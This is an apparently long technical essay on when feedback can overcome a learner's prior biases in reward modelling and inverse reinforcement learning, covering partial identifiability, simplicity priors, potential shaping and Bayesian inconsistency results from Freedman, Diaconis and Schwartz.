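So far, every comparison has been between a candid answer and one that isn't. If only one comparison in 100 is of this kind, the prior's share falls to a half after 1,600 comparisons, to 10% after 14,400 and to 1% after 158,400. The prior's share therefore depends on the number of observations that bear on the bias, not on the total size of the dataset. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, the share is 1.6% if one in 100 is of this kind, but 62% if one in 10,000 is. The second case is plausible, because in some preference datasets the chosen and rejected answers hardly differ in the values they express.

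Relevant comparisons also differ in how much information they provide. Information scales with the square of the feature difference, so a pair of answers that differ a tenth as much in candour provides a hundredth of the information. Near-unanimous choices are also less informative. If raters pick one answer 95% of the time, p(1−p) is about 0.05, a fifth of its value for an even split. Shen and colleagues compare this to a chess game between a champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either player is.

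Random clicking has a similar effect. If 30% of the choices between closely matched answers are random, and the learner accounts for this, each comparison provides about half as much information. This loss is acceptable for some uses. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) found in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* that, in simulations with moderate noise, replacing 30% of outcomes with random choices had little effect on how well their model ranked items.

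Features that vary together take more data to separate. Suppose candid answers also tend to be longer, so that the difference in candour between two answers has a correlation of 0.95 with the difference in length, and the learner knows nothing about how much raters like length. Only about a tenth of the information then bears on candour itself, so the learner needs about ten times as many comparisons. If a feature never differs between the answers being compared, the comparisons provide no information about it and the prior's share stays at 100%.

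Real reward models have thousands of such features. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes a linear reward model as a logistic regression on the differences between two answers' features, and lists 4,096 features for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter one. In such a model, it can be misleading to say that the whole prior is worth a single number of observations. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) makes this point about models of the dependence among many variables, where a prior with a nominal count of ν observations isn't necessarily worth ν observations, because the parameters are not independent.

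The theorem also holds for the Bradley–Terry model if the data cover every direction in which the scores can differ. Jayasinghe and colleagues proved it for a fixed number of items, with the scores constrained to sum to zero because only differences matter. Their consistency proof assumes that each pair's share of the comparisons stays above some fixed positive level. The normal limit also requires the average information per comparison to converge to a value that is positive in every identifiable direction.

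The theorem also requires more data when the model has more parameters. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2023) proves that, for a class of models that includes logistic regression, the theorem holds when n is much larger than d², where d is the number of parameters. The exact requirement depends on the model. The best earlier result required n to be much larger than d³. For 4,096 features, d² is about 17 million, so a dataset of a million comparisons falls well short. But this condition is only sufficient for the whole posterior to be approximately normal, and a bias in one direction may fade with much less data if the comparisons cover that direction well.

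The formula needs a precision, which a reward model's starting weights don't provide. Developers can measure something similar by repeating the earlier test, with two starting points, on larger and larger parts of the dataset. The number of relevant comparisons that halves the gap between the two models' scores corresponds to n₀, which was 16 in the candour example. A neural network may not follow the formula's curve beyond that point, so it is safer to keep measuring the gap than to extrapolate.

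### Long odds against a hypothesis

Some biases concern which of several distinct hypotheses is true, and here it is easier to count in bits. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds. Suppose the true hypothesis is that raters pick the candid answer 63% of the time, and its only rival is that they pick it half the time. The KL divergence between these predictions is about 0.05 bits per comparison, so on average

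log₂(odds after n comparisons) = log₂(prior odds) + 0.05n

If the prior odds on the truth are 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one to a trillion, and each comparison adds 0.05 bits of evidence on average, the learner reaches even odds after about 40/0.05 = 800 comparisons. The actual number could easily be 200 higher or lower by chance. Another 200 comparisons add ten bits, which makes the odds about 1,000 to one in favour of the truth.

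The number of comparisons needed to overcome a starting bias grows with the logarithm of the odds against the correct hypothesis. Squaring the odds from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻⁸⁰ only doubles the number, from 800 to 1,600. Weak evidence increases it much more. Jayasinghe and colleagues show that the evidence per comparison settles at the average KL divergence across pairs, weighted by how often raters compare each pair. If only one comparison in 100 can tell the two hypotheses apart, the average falls to 0.0005 bits, and a learner starting at odds of 2⁻⁴⁰ needs 80,000 comparisons to reach even odds.

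### The constant in simplicity priors

Simplicity priors are a well-known source of such long odds. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed that a learner consider every computable hypothesis and weight each by about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. K depends on the programming language, so the choice of language is also an initial bias.

The standard reply is the invariance theorem. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, prove it by building a universal machine that can imitate any other. Its input starts with a run of e zeros, which identifies machine number e, followed by a one and then a program for that machine. Any program for machine e therefore runs on the universal machine at a cost of e + 1 extra bits, so

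K(universal machine) ≤ K(machine e) + e + 1

The extra part works as an interpreter. If two languages can interpret each other, their values of K differ by at most a constant c that doesn't depend on the hypothesis. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives LISP and Python as an example.

In practice, the learner needs extra evidence to make up for c. Kolmogorov guessed in 1965 that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which he thought small enough that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically the same in any of them. But 400 bits is ten times the handicap in the candour example. If a change of language makes the true hypothesis 400 bits longer without changing its rival's length, the learner needs 8,000 more comparisons at 0.05 bits each, or 800,000 if only one in 100 is relevant. If the change also makes the rival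 400 bits shorter, both figures double.

The theorem does not guarantee that c is small. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) warns that c can be arbitrarily large and matters greatly for short strings. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is less concerned, arguing that the choice of reference machine matters only for short sequences, and matters less once the learner has background knowledge. But even a long sequence can contain little evidence about a particular learned value.

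Solomonoff also proved a bound on the learner's total prediction error. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) states the bound for a computable process that produces a sequence of zeros and ones. The expected sum of the squared errors in the learner's predicted probabilities is at most K × ln(2)/2, where K is the complexity of the process. An extra 400 bits of complexity raises this limit by about 139, which allows nearly 14,000 more predictions that are each off by 0.1.

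*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that no real learner can rely on this guarantee. Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, so real learners have to approximate it, and no computable approximation behaves the same way in the limit. Its defenders therefore cannot use convergence to answer the worry about language and also use approximations to answer the worry about computability. The arithmetic still holds for a computable learner with an explicit list of hypotheses, because evidence outweighs the prior odds against any listed hypothesis at the same rate as before. But the objection does mean that, for hypotheses missing from the list, the starting bias is not a constant that more data will eventually outweigh.

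## Find what the feedback cannot distinguish

Some starting biases survive any amount of feedback because the feedback has no bearing on them. The learner that had to separate candour from length needed about ten times as many comparisons when the two had a correlation of 0.95. It would need about 50 times as many at 0.99 and about 500 times as many at 0.999. If the two always go together, no number of comparisons is enough. Statisticians call a model partially identified when the data determine some function of its parameters but leave a range of possible values for the quantity of interest.

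### Two features that always coincide

Suppose an assistant's reward for an answer is

reward = w₁ × honesty + w₂ × pleasantness

where each feature is either 0 or 1. In the training data, every honest answer is pleasant and every dishonest one is unpleasant. Each informative comparison therefore sets an answer worth w₁ + w₂ against an answer worth zero. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters pick the honest, pleasant answer with probability σ(w₁ + w₂). If they do so 73% of the time, a learner with enough comparisons will conclude that w₁ + w₂ = 1. But it can't go further, because weights of (0,1), (1,0) and (5,−4) all predict the same choices.

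Let the learner start with independent normal priors of variance 1, with mean a for w₁ and mean b for w₂. It is easiest to follow the sum and the difference of the weights. Because the variances are equal, the sum and the difference are independent under the prior, so finding out the sum tells the learner nothing about the difference. The mean of the sum moves to 1, while the mean of the difference stays at a − b. Since w₁ is half the sum plus half the difference, its posterior mean settles at

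(1 + a − b)/2

The table shows where four learners end up. The last two columns use each learner's final average weights.

| Starting means (honesty, pleasantness) | Final means | Picks honest and pleasant over neither | Picks honest but unpleasant over dishonest but pleasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 73% | 27% |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 73% | 73% |
| (3, 3) | (0.5, 0.5) | 73% | 50% |
| (3, 4) | (0, 1) | 73% | 27% |

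The learner that started at (3,4) put too much weight on the features overall and favoured pleasantness over honesty. The comparisons removed the first bias completely and left the second unchanged. The learners that started at (0,1) and (1,0) will always fit the data equally well, and their judgements differ only when an honest answer displeases someone. A developer who trained models from both starts and compared them on more of the same data would find no difference, so the test has to include answers where honesty and pleasantness don't go together.

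A learner can also come to favor one value when it favored neither at the start. Suppose both prior means are zero, but the learner is more certain about honesty, with a variance of 0.1 for w₁ and 1 for w₂. When it learns that the weights sum to 1, it assigns most of the change to w₂, the less certain weight, and settles at about 0.09 for honesty and 0.91 for pleasantness.

### The part of the prior that Bayes' rule never updates

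Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, gives the general form of this result. Let θ stand for all the parameters and φ for the function of θ that determines the distribution of the data, which is w₁ + w₂ in the example. As data accumulate, the learner becomes certain of the true value φ₀, and its posterior approaches

p(θ | φ = φ₀)

This is the prior over θ, restricted to the values that agree with φ₀. Any two values of θ with the same φ have the same likelihood, so their relative odds never change. For the learner that started at (0,1), those weights are still about 2.7 times as plausible as (1,0) after a million comparisons.

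Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, explains that a learner can always calculate a posterior if the prior is a genuine probability distribution over all the parameters, but that for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. In the example, the difference between the two weights is such a quantity.

The learner's stated uncertainty can also be misleading. The standard deviation of w₁ falls from 1 to about 0.71 and then stops falling. The learner that started at (0,1) therefore has a 95% interval for w₁ of about −1.4 to 1.4, although the comparisons alone are consistent with any value. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, found that such narrowing is general. In large samples, the region where a Bayesian posterior is most concentrated omits part of the range consistent with the data,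 while frequentist confidence sets extend slightly beyond that range. The omission matters most when the truth fits the prior badly, a problem Gustafson examined in *On the behaviour of Bayesian credible intervals in partially identified models* (2012). If the true weights are (2,−1), for example, our learner's interval will permanently exclude the true w₁.

Researchers disagree about whether the learner's distribution over the remaining values is useful. Gustafson (2011) examines this using clinical trials in which some people always take the treatment, some never do, and the rest follow their assignment. Nobody observes how the people who never take it would have responded to it. If 60% follow their assignment, the average effect in the whole population could lie anywhere in an interval 0.4 wide, even with unlimited patients. With flat priors, the shape of the Bayesian's distribution across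 that interval depends on how many people are in each group, which can be learned from the trial, so the prior does not entirely determine the shape in advance.

But in that example the data added little beyond the interval itself, raising the typical density at the true value by only 2.4%. Careful use of the prior mattered more, raising the density by about 15% compared with cutting off the parts of the prior outside the interval. Gustafson calculated these gains by drawing the true values from the prior, so they apply when the prior is right. A developer who suspects that the prior is biased cannot count on them.

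Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*, avoid the problem by inferring the set of permitted values, which requires no prior over the values within it. A developer using this approach would ask whether the data are consistent with a positive weight on honesty, and whether they are consistent with a negative one. Here they are consistent with both, and reporting that is a much better warning than reporting an estimate of zero with an error bar.

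### What comparisons leave open

Reward models are ambiguous in this way even when no two features coincide. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback is partially identified, though it can still produce useful policies.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Since only differences in score matter, adding a constant to every score changes nothing. When people only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can even differ between prompts. That variation won't affect a model that learns to choose among answers to each prompt, but it would affect a developer who used one cut-off score to filter answers to many prompts.

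The scale of the reward matters because, in the training objective that subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The Bradley–Terry model fixes the scale by assuming a fixed amount of noise in people's choices, but a more flexible model can leave the scale undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies models that learn both an average reward and a standard deviation for each answer. In these models, multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every predicted comparison unchanged.

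The paper proves that two additional questions about individual answers are enough to remove the ambiguity. Each is about whether an answer's value exceeds a threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer's value is normally distributed, exceeding 0 in 84% of cases and 1 in 50%. The 50% figure implies that the mean is 1, and the 84% figure then implies that the standard deviation is also about 1. More ordinary comparisons could not have determined either the mean or the standard deviation.

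### What behaviour leaves open

A system can also learn values by watching what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, usually in a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward at each step. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1.

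Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards under which an observed policy is optimal, and found that there are typically many. One of them is always a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Their algorithms choose among these rewards by a rule of thumb, preferring one that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as much as possible. This preference may be sensible, but it comes from the designer, and more demonstrations would not supply it.

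A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state and add

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 when the user is satisfied and 0 otherwise. An assistant now earns 9 points for moving a user into the satisfied state, loses 1 point for each further step the user stays there, and loses 10 if the user leaves it. The penalties for staying for ever, discounted to the moment of entry, add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which is 9. If the user leaves at the very next step, the discounted penalty is also 9. Every course of action therefore ends up with the same total as before, even though the new reward appears to value satisfaction highly.

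*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that potential shaping always preserves the optimal policy. It also proved that, without assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to do so is multiplying the reward by a positive number. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extended this to cases where some facts about the environment are known.

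If the environment is fixed and fully known, even more rewards fit. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, considered an agent that usually takes good actions but gives every action some probability, with better actions more likely. The value of a state to this agent is the total it can expect from that state onwards. Cao and colleagues proved that for any assignment of values to states, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy:

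f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

Here f is the reward, π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, v is the chosen value function and λ sets how random the agent is. With 100 states and four actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy gives 300 independent constraints on them, because the four probabilities in each state sum to one, so 100 degrees of freedom remain.

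The free numbers exist because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for where it leads. Someone might read a long report because they enjoy reading it or because they want to know its contents later. Cao and colleagues point out that many popular methods tacitly assume the demonstrator cares only about the immediate reward. This assumption removes the ambiguity, but if it is wrong, the resulting error won't fade with more demonstrations.

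### Which ambiguities matter later

It is often unnecessary to identify a reward exactly. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treated both a source of data and a later use as functions of the reward. If f(R) is the data that reward R would generate and g(R) is what the developer wants to compute from it, the data are sufficient when

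f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. Skalse and colleagues then worked out what several sources leave open with unlimited data. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a fragment is a piece of one.

| Source of data | What remains open about the reward |
|---|---|
| The policy of an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a noisily rational agent | Potential shaping, and how reward is divided among an action's possible outcomes |
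| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping that treats all starting states alike, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps only |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least the scale, and in some environments much more |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about rewards than perfect ones. If raters always choose the better answer, their choices show only the order of the rewards. If they choose it 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies a reward difference of 1, and if they choose it 95% of the time, a difference of about 3. The sizes of these differences matter when a system must weigh a safe option against a gamble. But as Skalse and colleagues stress, this extra information depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

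Most of the ambiguities in the table are harmless for finding an optimal policy in the environment where the learning took place. Noiseless comparisons are the main exception. The ambiguity in the weights on honesty and pleasantness is also harmless, as long as every honest answer continues to please people.

A change of environment can make the same ambiguity serious. Suppose an action leads to outcome A half the time and outcome B the other half, and a person's behaviour reveals only that the action's average reward is 1. Both outcomes might be worth 1, or A might be worth 11 and B −9. In a new environment where the action leads to A 90% of the time, its average reward is still 1 in the first case but 9 in the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the two environments differ, data of this kind put essentially no constraint on the average rewards in the new one. The theorem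 assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself. When the data leave the learned reward unconstrained in this way, the system's behaviour in the new environment depends on the learner's initial biases.

### Varied environments and better questions

The obvious remedy is to collect feedback in which the competing explanations predict different things. For example, someone who reads a work report the day before leaving the job probably enjoys reading it, since it will soon be of little use to them there. Cao and colleagues proved that observing two agents with the same reward is typically enough to determine that reward up to a constant, if the agents discount the future differently or act in sufficiently different environments. With 100 states and four actions, the two policies give 400 equations for 200 unknown values, which is sufficient if the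 equations are varied enough. If the environments are too similar, the equations nearly repeat each other, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) lets the learner choose the environments in which it observes the agent. If it can choose any environment, it can identify a reward on d states to within ε using a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε), so even a very large problem needs relatively few. For a learner with a restricted choice, the paper gives a method that repeatedly picks the environment that eliminates the most candidate rewards.

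Without a new environment, a developer needs an assumption about the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers the assumption that the reward depends only on the state, not on the action. Potential shaping usually violates this assumption, because actions that lead to different next states receive different bonuses. If only constant shaping functions satisfy it, the reward is determined up to a constant. Whether this condition holds depends on how actions affect the next state, and a developer can check it before collecting any data.

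Language-model developers can change the questions they ask raters more easily than they can change the world. In the two-feature example, a comparison between an honest but unpleasant answer and a dishonest but pleasant one depends directly on w₁ − w₂. The learner's prior for this difference has a variance of 2, or a precision of 0.5. If raters split 73 to 27, each comparison carries about 0.2 units of information, so the prior carries as much information as 2.5 such comparisons. About 23 of them would reduce the prior's share to 10%, whereas a million of the original comparisons did not reduce it at all.

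One way to find such questions is to train models from different starting points, have them score many candidate answers, and ask raters about the answers the models disagree on most. This misses any bias that all the models share. It also fails if the raters can't see the difference between the answers. For example, a rater who can't tell an honest answer from one that merely seems honest will reward both equally in every comparison, so someone with better information has to check the answers.

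*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) takes a related approach with features that a network learns. It splits the network's representation into a part that affects the reward and a spurious part that only accompanies it. The paper proves that the network can recover the first part, up to a reversible relabelling, if the data come from environments that change only the spurious part, in sufficiently varied ways. The theorem also requires the representation to keep all the information relevant to reward. In practice, it is hard to know whether a new set of prompts or raters has changed only the spurious part. For example, pleasantness isn't spurious for a group of raters who value it for its own sake.

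When better feedback is unavailable, a developer can at least measure the possible damage. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the framework of Skalse and colleagues, which only determines whether an ambiguity could matter. They observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit and then act as if it were the true one. Their alternative is to choose the output x whose worst possible loss is smallest:

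minimise over x: the maximum loss(r, x) over all rewards r that fit the feedback

The remaining worst-case loss measures how uninformative the feedback is for the intended use. Suppose the weights on honesty and pleasantness lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, and the loss is the error in predicting a difference in reward. An honest, pleasant answer always earns 1 more than an answer that is neither, so the worst-case loss for that comparison is zero. The difference between an honest but unpleasant answer and a dishonest but pleasant one could be anything from −1 to 1. The safest prediction is 0, which could be wrong by at most 1, while a learner that put all its weight on pleasantness would predict −1 and could be wrong by 2. The method keeps the starting bias from determining the prediction and identifies the uses for which the developer needs more feedback, though it can't remove the ambiguity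 itself.

### Values and mistakes

People's behaviour depends on both what they want and how they pursue it. If they make systematic mistakes, a learner cannot fully separate the two, even by watching them in every possible environment. For example, a rater who prefers flattering answers might value flattery, or might value accuracy and be easily fooled.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a planner that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. Even a learner that knows the person's policy perfectly cannot determine the reward from it alone, because every reward can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. Using an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, they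 add that whatever the learner does, its regret will be at least half the maximum possible under some reward that fits the policy.

A natural reply is that such planners are contrived and that a preference for simple explanations would exclude them. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this with Kolmogorov complexity, the program length K that Solomonoff's prior uses. Three absurd explanations all fit:

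- The person wants nothing and simply follows this policy.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational.
- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always picks the worst action by their own standards.

Any pair (p, R) that fits contains a description of the policy, since a short program can apply p to R. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd explanation needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so its length is within a small constant of the minimum. A sensible pair (p, R) is also nearly the same length as its reversal (−p, −R), in which the person wants the opposite of R and pursues it backwards, because the reversal adds only two minus signs. A simplicity prior therefore gives similar probabilities to a person's values and to their exact opposite.

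The argument that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture and support it by pointing to how detailed human irrationality is. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for chocolate more than how much they will pay for wine, and a full account of a person's biases would have to include such facts. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear the arguments. But perhaps the shortest description of people's behaviour does include their real goals and mistakes. The sensible pair would then be nearly as simple as the absurd ones, and would still have no clear advantage over them or over its own reversal.

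The result also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has a one-character program and all the others have extremely long ones, but they would already have to know which pair is correct. This would only move the problem into the choice of language.

Evidence overcame the trillion-to-one odds in the candour example, but it can't overcome these odds, because all the pairs predict the same behaviour and each observation therefore supplies zero bits. If the sensible pair were 1,000 bits longer than an absurd one, the odds against it would remain 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one however many observations we made.

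Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as approximately rational behaviour. People routinely judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must already share some assumptions that do not come from observation alone. A developer could assume, for instance, that raters judge better after checking the facts, and give those judgements more weight. Behaviour alone cannot confirm such an assumption, so the developer has to defend it on other grounds.

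Standard reward modelling already contains a normative assumption. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a rater's errors are random and that the better answer is the more likely choice. If raters pick flattering answers 70% of the time, the fitted model gives flattery a higher reward, because it assumes the raters were not systematically fooled.

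## Check whether the space of possible values is too large for the guarantees

The most reassuring results so far apply to learners with a short list of unknowns, such as one approval rate or the weights on a fixed set of features. Statisticians call a model infinite-dimensional, or nonparametric, when no finite list of numbers can describe the unknown quantity, which is usually a function. A reward over all possible answers is such a function unless the developer ties it to a fixed set of features, because answers can be any length and each could get a score unrelated to all the others. Limiting the length makes the number of answers finite but hardly helps. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens, and no dataset will cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

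Castillo (2024), in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics*, warns that the prior's influence in nonparametric models usually persists unless the statistician chooses the prior with special care.

### A prior that includes the truth and never finds it

Suppose an assistant learns how good its answers are by counting how many attempts each user needs before accepting one. The count can be 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit. In fact each attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, so the chance of needing exactly k attempts is (1/4)(3/4)^(k−1). The learner's prior covers two sorts of hypothesis:

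- Q: each attempt succeeds with probability 3/4.
- H(m), one for every whole number m: the counts follow the true distribution, except that nobody ever needs more than m attempts.

A neighbourhood of the truth here means all the distributions that nearly match the true probabilities for some finite list of counts. As m grows, the probabilities under H(m) approach the true ones for every count. Each H(m) has positive prior probability, so every neighbourhood of the truth does too, and the truth is in the prior's support.

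But the first user who needs more than m attempts rules out H(m) for good. Until then, each user's count favours H(m) over Q by a factor of about 9 on average, because the KL divergence between the truth and Q is 2 log 3. If the prior odds on H(m) against Q are 9 to the power −2ᵐ, H(m) needs about 2ᵐ users to become as probable as Q.

| Cap (m) | Users needed to draw level with Q | Average wait for a user above the cap |
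|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 18 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 315 |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | about 5,600 |

At every stage some caps have not been exceeded, but the hypotheses with those caps have far too little probability to affect the result. As the number of users grows, the learner approaches certainty that three-quarters of attempts succeed, when only a quarter do.

In *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, David Freedman (1963) considered true distributions that give positive probability to infinitely many outcomes. He proved that for any wrong distribution, there is a prior that has the truth in its support but whose posterior still converges to the wrong distribution with probability one. Freedman explains that a finite dataset carries information about only finitely many outcomes, while the learner has to draw conclusions about all of them.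 A strong enough bias about the rare outcomes can then decide the result.

In 1965 Freedman added that most combinations of a prior and a truth are inconsistent. He was using "most" in the topological sense that Belot later used, and a typical prior in that sense need not resemble one that anybody would choose. Diaconis and Freedman concede in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986) that Freedman built the 1963 priors to fail, and they report that Bayesians usually object that nobody would use those priors.

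Stick-breaking is a remedy for counts like these. It breaks a random fraction off a stick of length one to set the probability of the first outcome, then breaks a random fraction off what remains for the second, and so on. If the fractions are independent, can fall in any interval between 0 and 1, and are large enough on average to use up the stick, the prior is consistent at every distribution. The learner can hold almost any prior beliefs about the first thousand outcomes and use stick-breaking only for the rest.

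*On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) showed that mixing a consistent prior of this kind with a single extra hypothesis can make it inconsistent. The earlier repair for a narrow prior, which was to add a 1% share of a broader one, is therefore less dependable in an infinite-dimensional model and may not work for every truth in the support.

### A reasonable prior that settles on the wrong centre

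Diaconis and Freedman's own example used a prior that statisticians had actually proposed. Suppose raters score an answer on a continuous scale, and each score is

score = θ + error

where θ is the answer's true quality. The learner doesn't know how the errors are distributed, only that they are symmetric around zero. It gives θ a standard normal prior and gives the error distribution a Dirichlet prior, a common way of spreading probability over all distributions. This Dirichlet prior is centred on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, and adjusted to make every distribution symmetric.

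The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of every symmetric error distribution. But for certain smooth error distributions with three peaks, the estimate of θ does not converge to θ. With many scores, it is close to θ + γ about half the time and close to θ − γ the other half, where γ is a fixed distance. The mean or median of the scores would converge to θ.

When no two scores are equal, the learner behaves almost as if it knew the errors were Cauchy. It therefore favours the θ that makes this average smallest:

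H(θ) = average of log[1 + (score − θ)²]

Let the true θ be 0 and, for simplicity, suppose that half the scores are close to 2 and half are close to −2. The average is log 5, or about 1.61, at θ = 0, and log 4, or about 1.39, at θ = 1.73 and θ = −1.73. Each score multiplies the odds against the true value by 1.25 on average, so 100 scores multiply them by about five billion. Chance determines which of the two wrong values the learner favours. Three more positive scores than negative ones favour 1.73 over −1.73 by about 2,700 to one, so the learner is nearly always confident in one of the two values but occasionally switches to the other.

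The failure depends on both the Cauchy assumption and the shape of the true error distribution. The estimate is consistent if that distribution rises to a single peak and then falls, and using a normal distribution in place of the Cauchy would also have prevented the problem. In a comment printed with Diaconis and Freedman's paper, Andrew Barron blamed the Dirichlet prior, calling it a poor choice for this problem. Every distribution drawn from that prior is discrete, with all its probability on separate points, whereas the errors vary continuously. Diaconis and Freedman replied to objections of this sort that after any failure one can find some property that the prior excluded. They concluded that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have".

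A prior that looks neutral can still give inconsistent estimates. In *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (1998), Diaconis and Freedman studied responses that depend in an unknown way on an endless list of yes-or-no features. This describes a reward for text fairly well. Their prior was a mixture of simpler ones, each using only the first k features. The estimates were consistent for every possible truth when these simpler priors were standard normal, but usually inconsistent when they were flat.

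### Schwartz's theorem

In both failures, the prior put no probability near the truth as measured by KL divergence, which determines how fast data lower a hypothesis's probability relative to the truth. Every H(m) gives zero probability to counts that occur, so its divergence from the truth is infinite, however large m is. A discrete error distribution is infinitely far from a continuous one for a similar reason.

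Lorraine Schwartz proved in *On Bayes Procedures* (1965) that, when observations are independent draws from the same distribution, two conditions are enough for the posterior probability of a given neighbourhood of the truth to approach 1 as data accumulate. First, the prior must give positive probability to every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of the true distribution. Second, there must be tests that distinguish the truth from everything outside the given neighbourhood, with error probabilities that shrink uniformly to zero as the sample grows. The second condition can fail when the space of possible values is too large.

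- For every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses in V whose KL divergence from the truth is below ε.
- Some statistical test separates the truth from everything outside V, with error rates that go to zero for all the alternatives at once.

Then, with probability one, the posterior probability of everything outside V goes to zero. In the proof, that probability is a fraction, A/B. B is the prior-weighted average, over all hypotheses, of each hypothesis's likelihood divided by the truth's likelihood. A is the part of that average that comes from hypotheses outside V. If a suitable test exists, applying it to separate blocks of data and pooling the results makes the error rates fall exponentially, which forces A below e^(−cn) for some positive c. The first condition keeps B above e^(−εn) for any positive ε once n is large enough. If ε is smaller than c, A/B therefore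 goes to zero as n grows.

A hypothesis can be very close to the truth in total variation distance and still lose log-likelihood quickly relative to the truth. In one of Schwartz's examples, the truth is a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, and hypothesis θ gives almost no probability to the stretch from 0 to θ. For θ = 0.01, the total variation distance from the truth is less than 0.02. But about one observation in 100 falls in that stretch, and each lowers the hypothesis's log-likelihood by about 99 units, so the average loss is nearly 1 unit per observation. The hypothesis θ = 0.2 is much farther from the truth in total variation but loses only about 0.74 units per observation.

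The learner still finds the truth with a uniform prior over θ, because hypotheses with a tiny θ keep enough probability to dominate the posterior eventually, but it fails with a prior that is extremely thin near zero. So the prior decides whether the learner finds the truth, even though there is only one unknown and every total variation neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability. The example also shows that Schwartz's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since the learner succeeds with the uniform prior, which fails the first condition. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which, if the model excludes the truth, the posterior settles near the hypothesis closest to it in KL divergence.

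### How fast a bias fades

Consistency puts no limit on how much data a learner needs. To describe how quickly the posterior concentrates around the truth, statisticians use a contraction rate. This is a distance εₙ that shrinks as the number of observations n grows, while the posterior probability of all hypotheses more than a fixed multiple of εₙ from the truth goes to zero. The general theorem, which Castillo takes from Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, strengthens Schwartz's conditions. The prior must give KL neighbourhoods of radius εₙ a probability of at least e^(−Cnεₙ²) for some constant C, and the set of plausible hypotheses must not be too complex.

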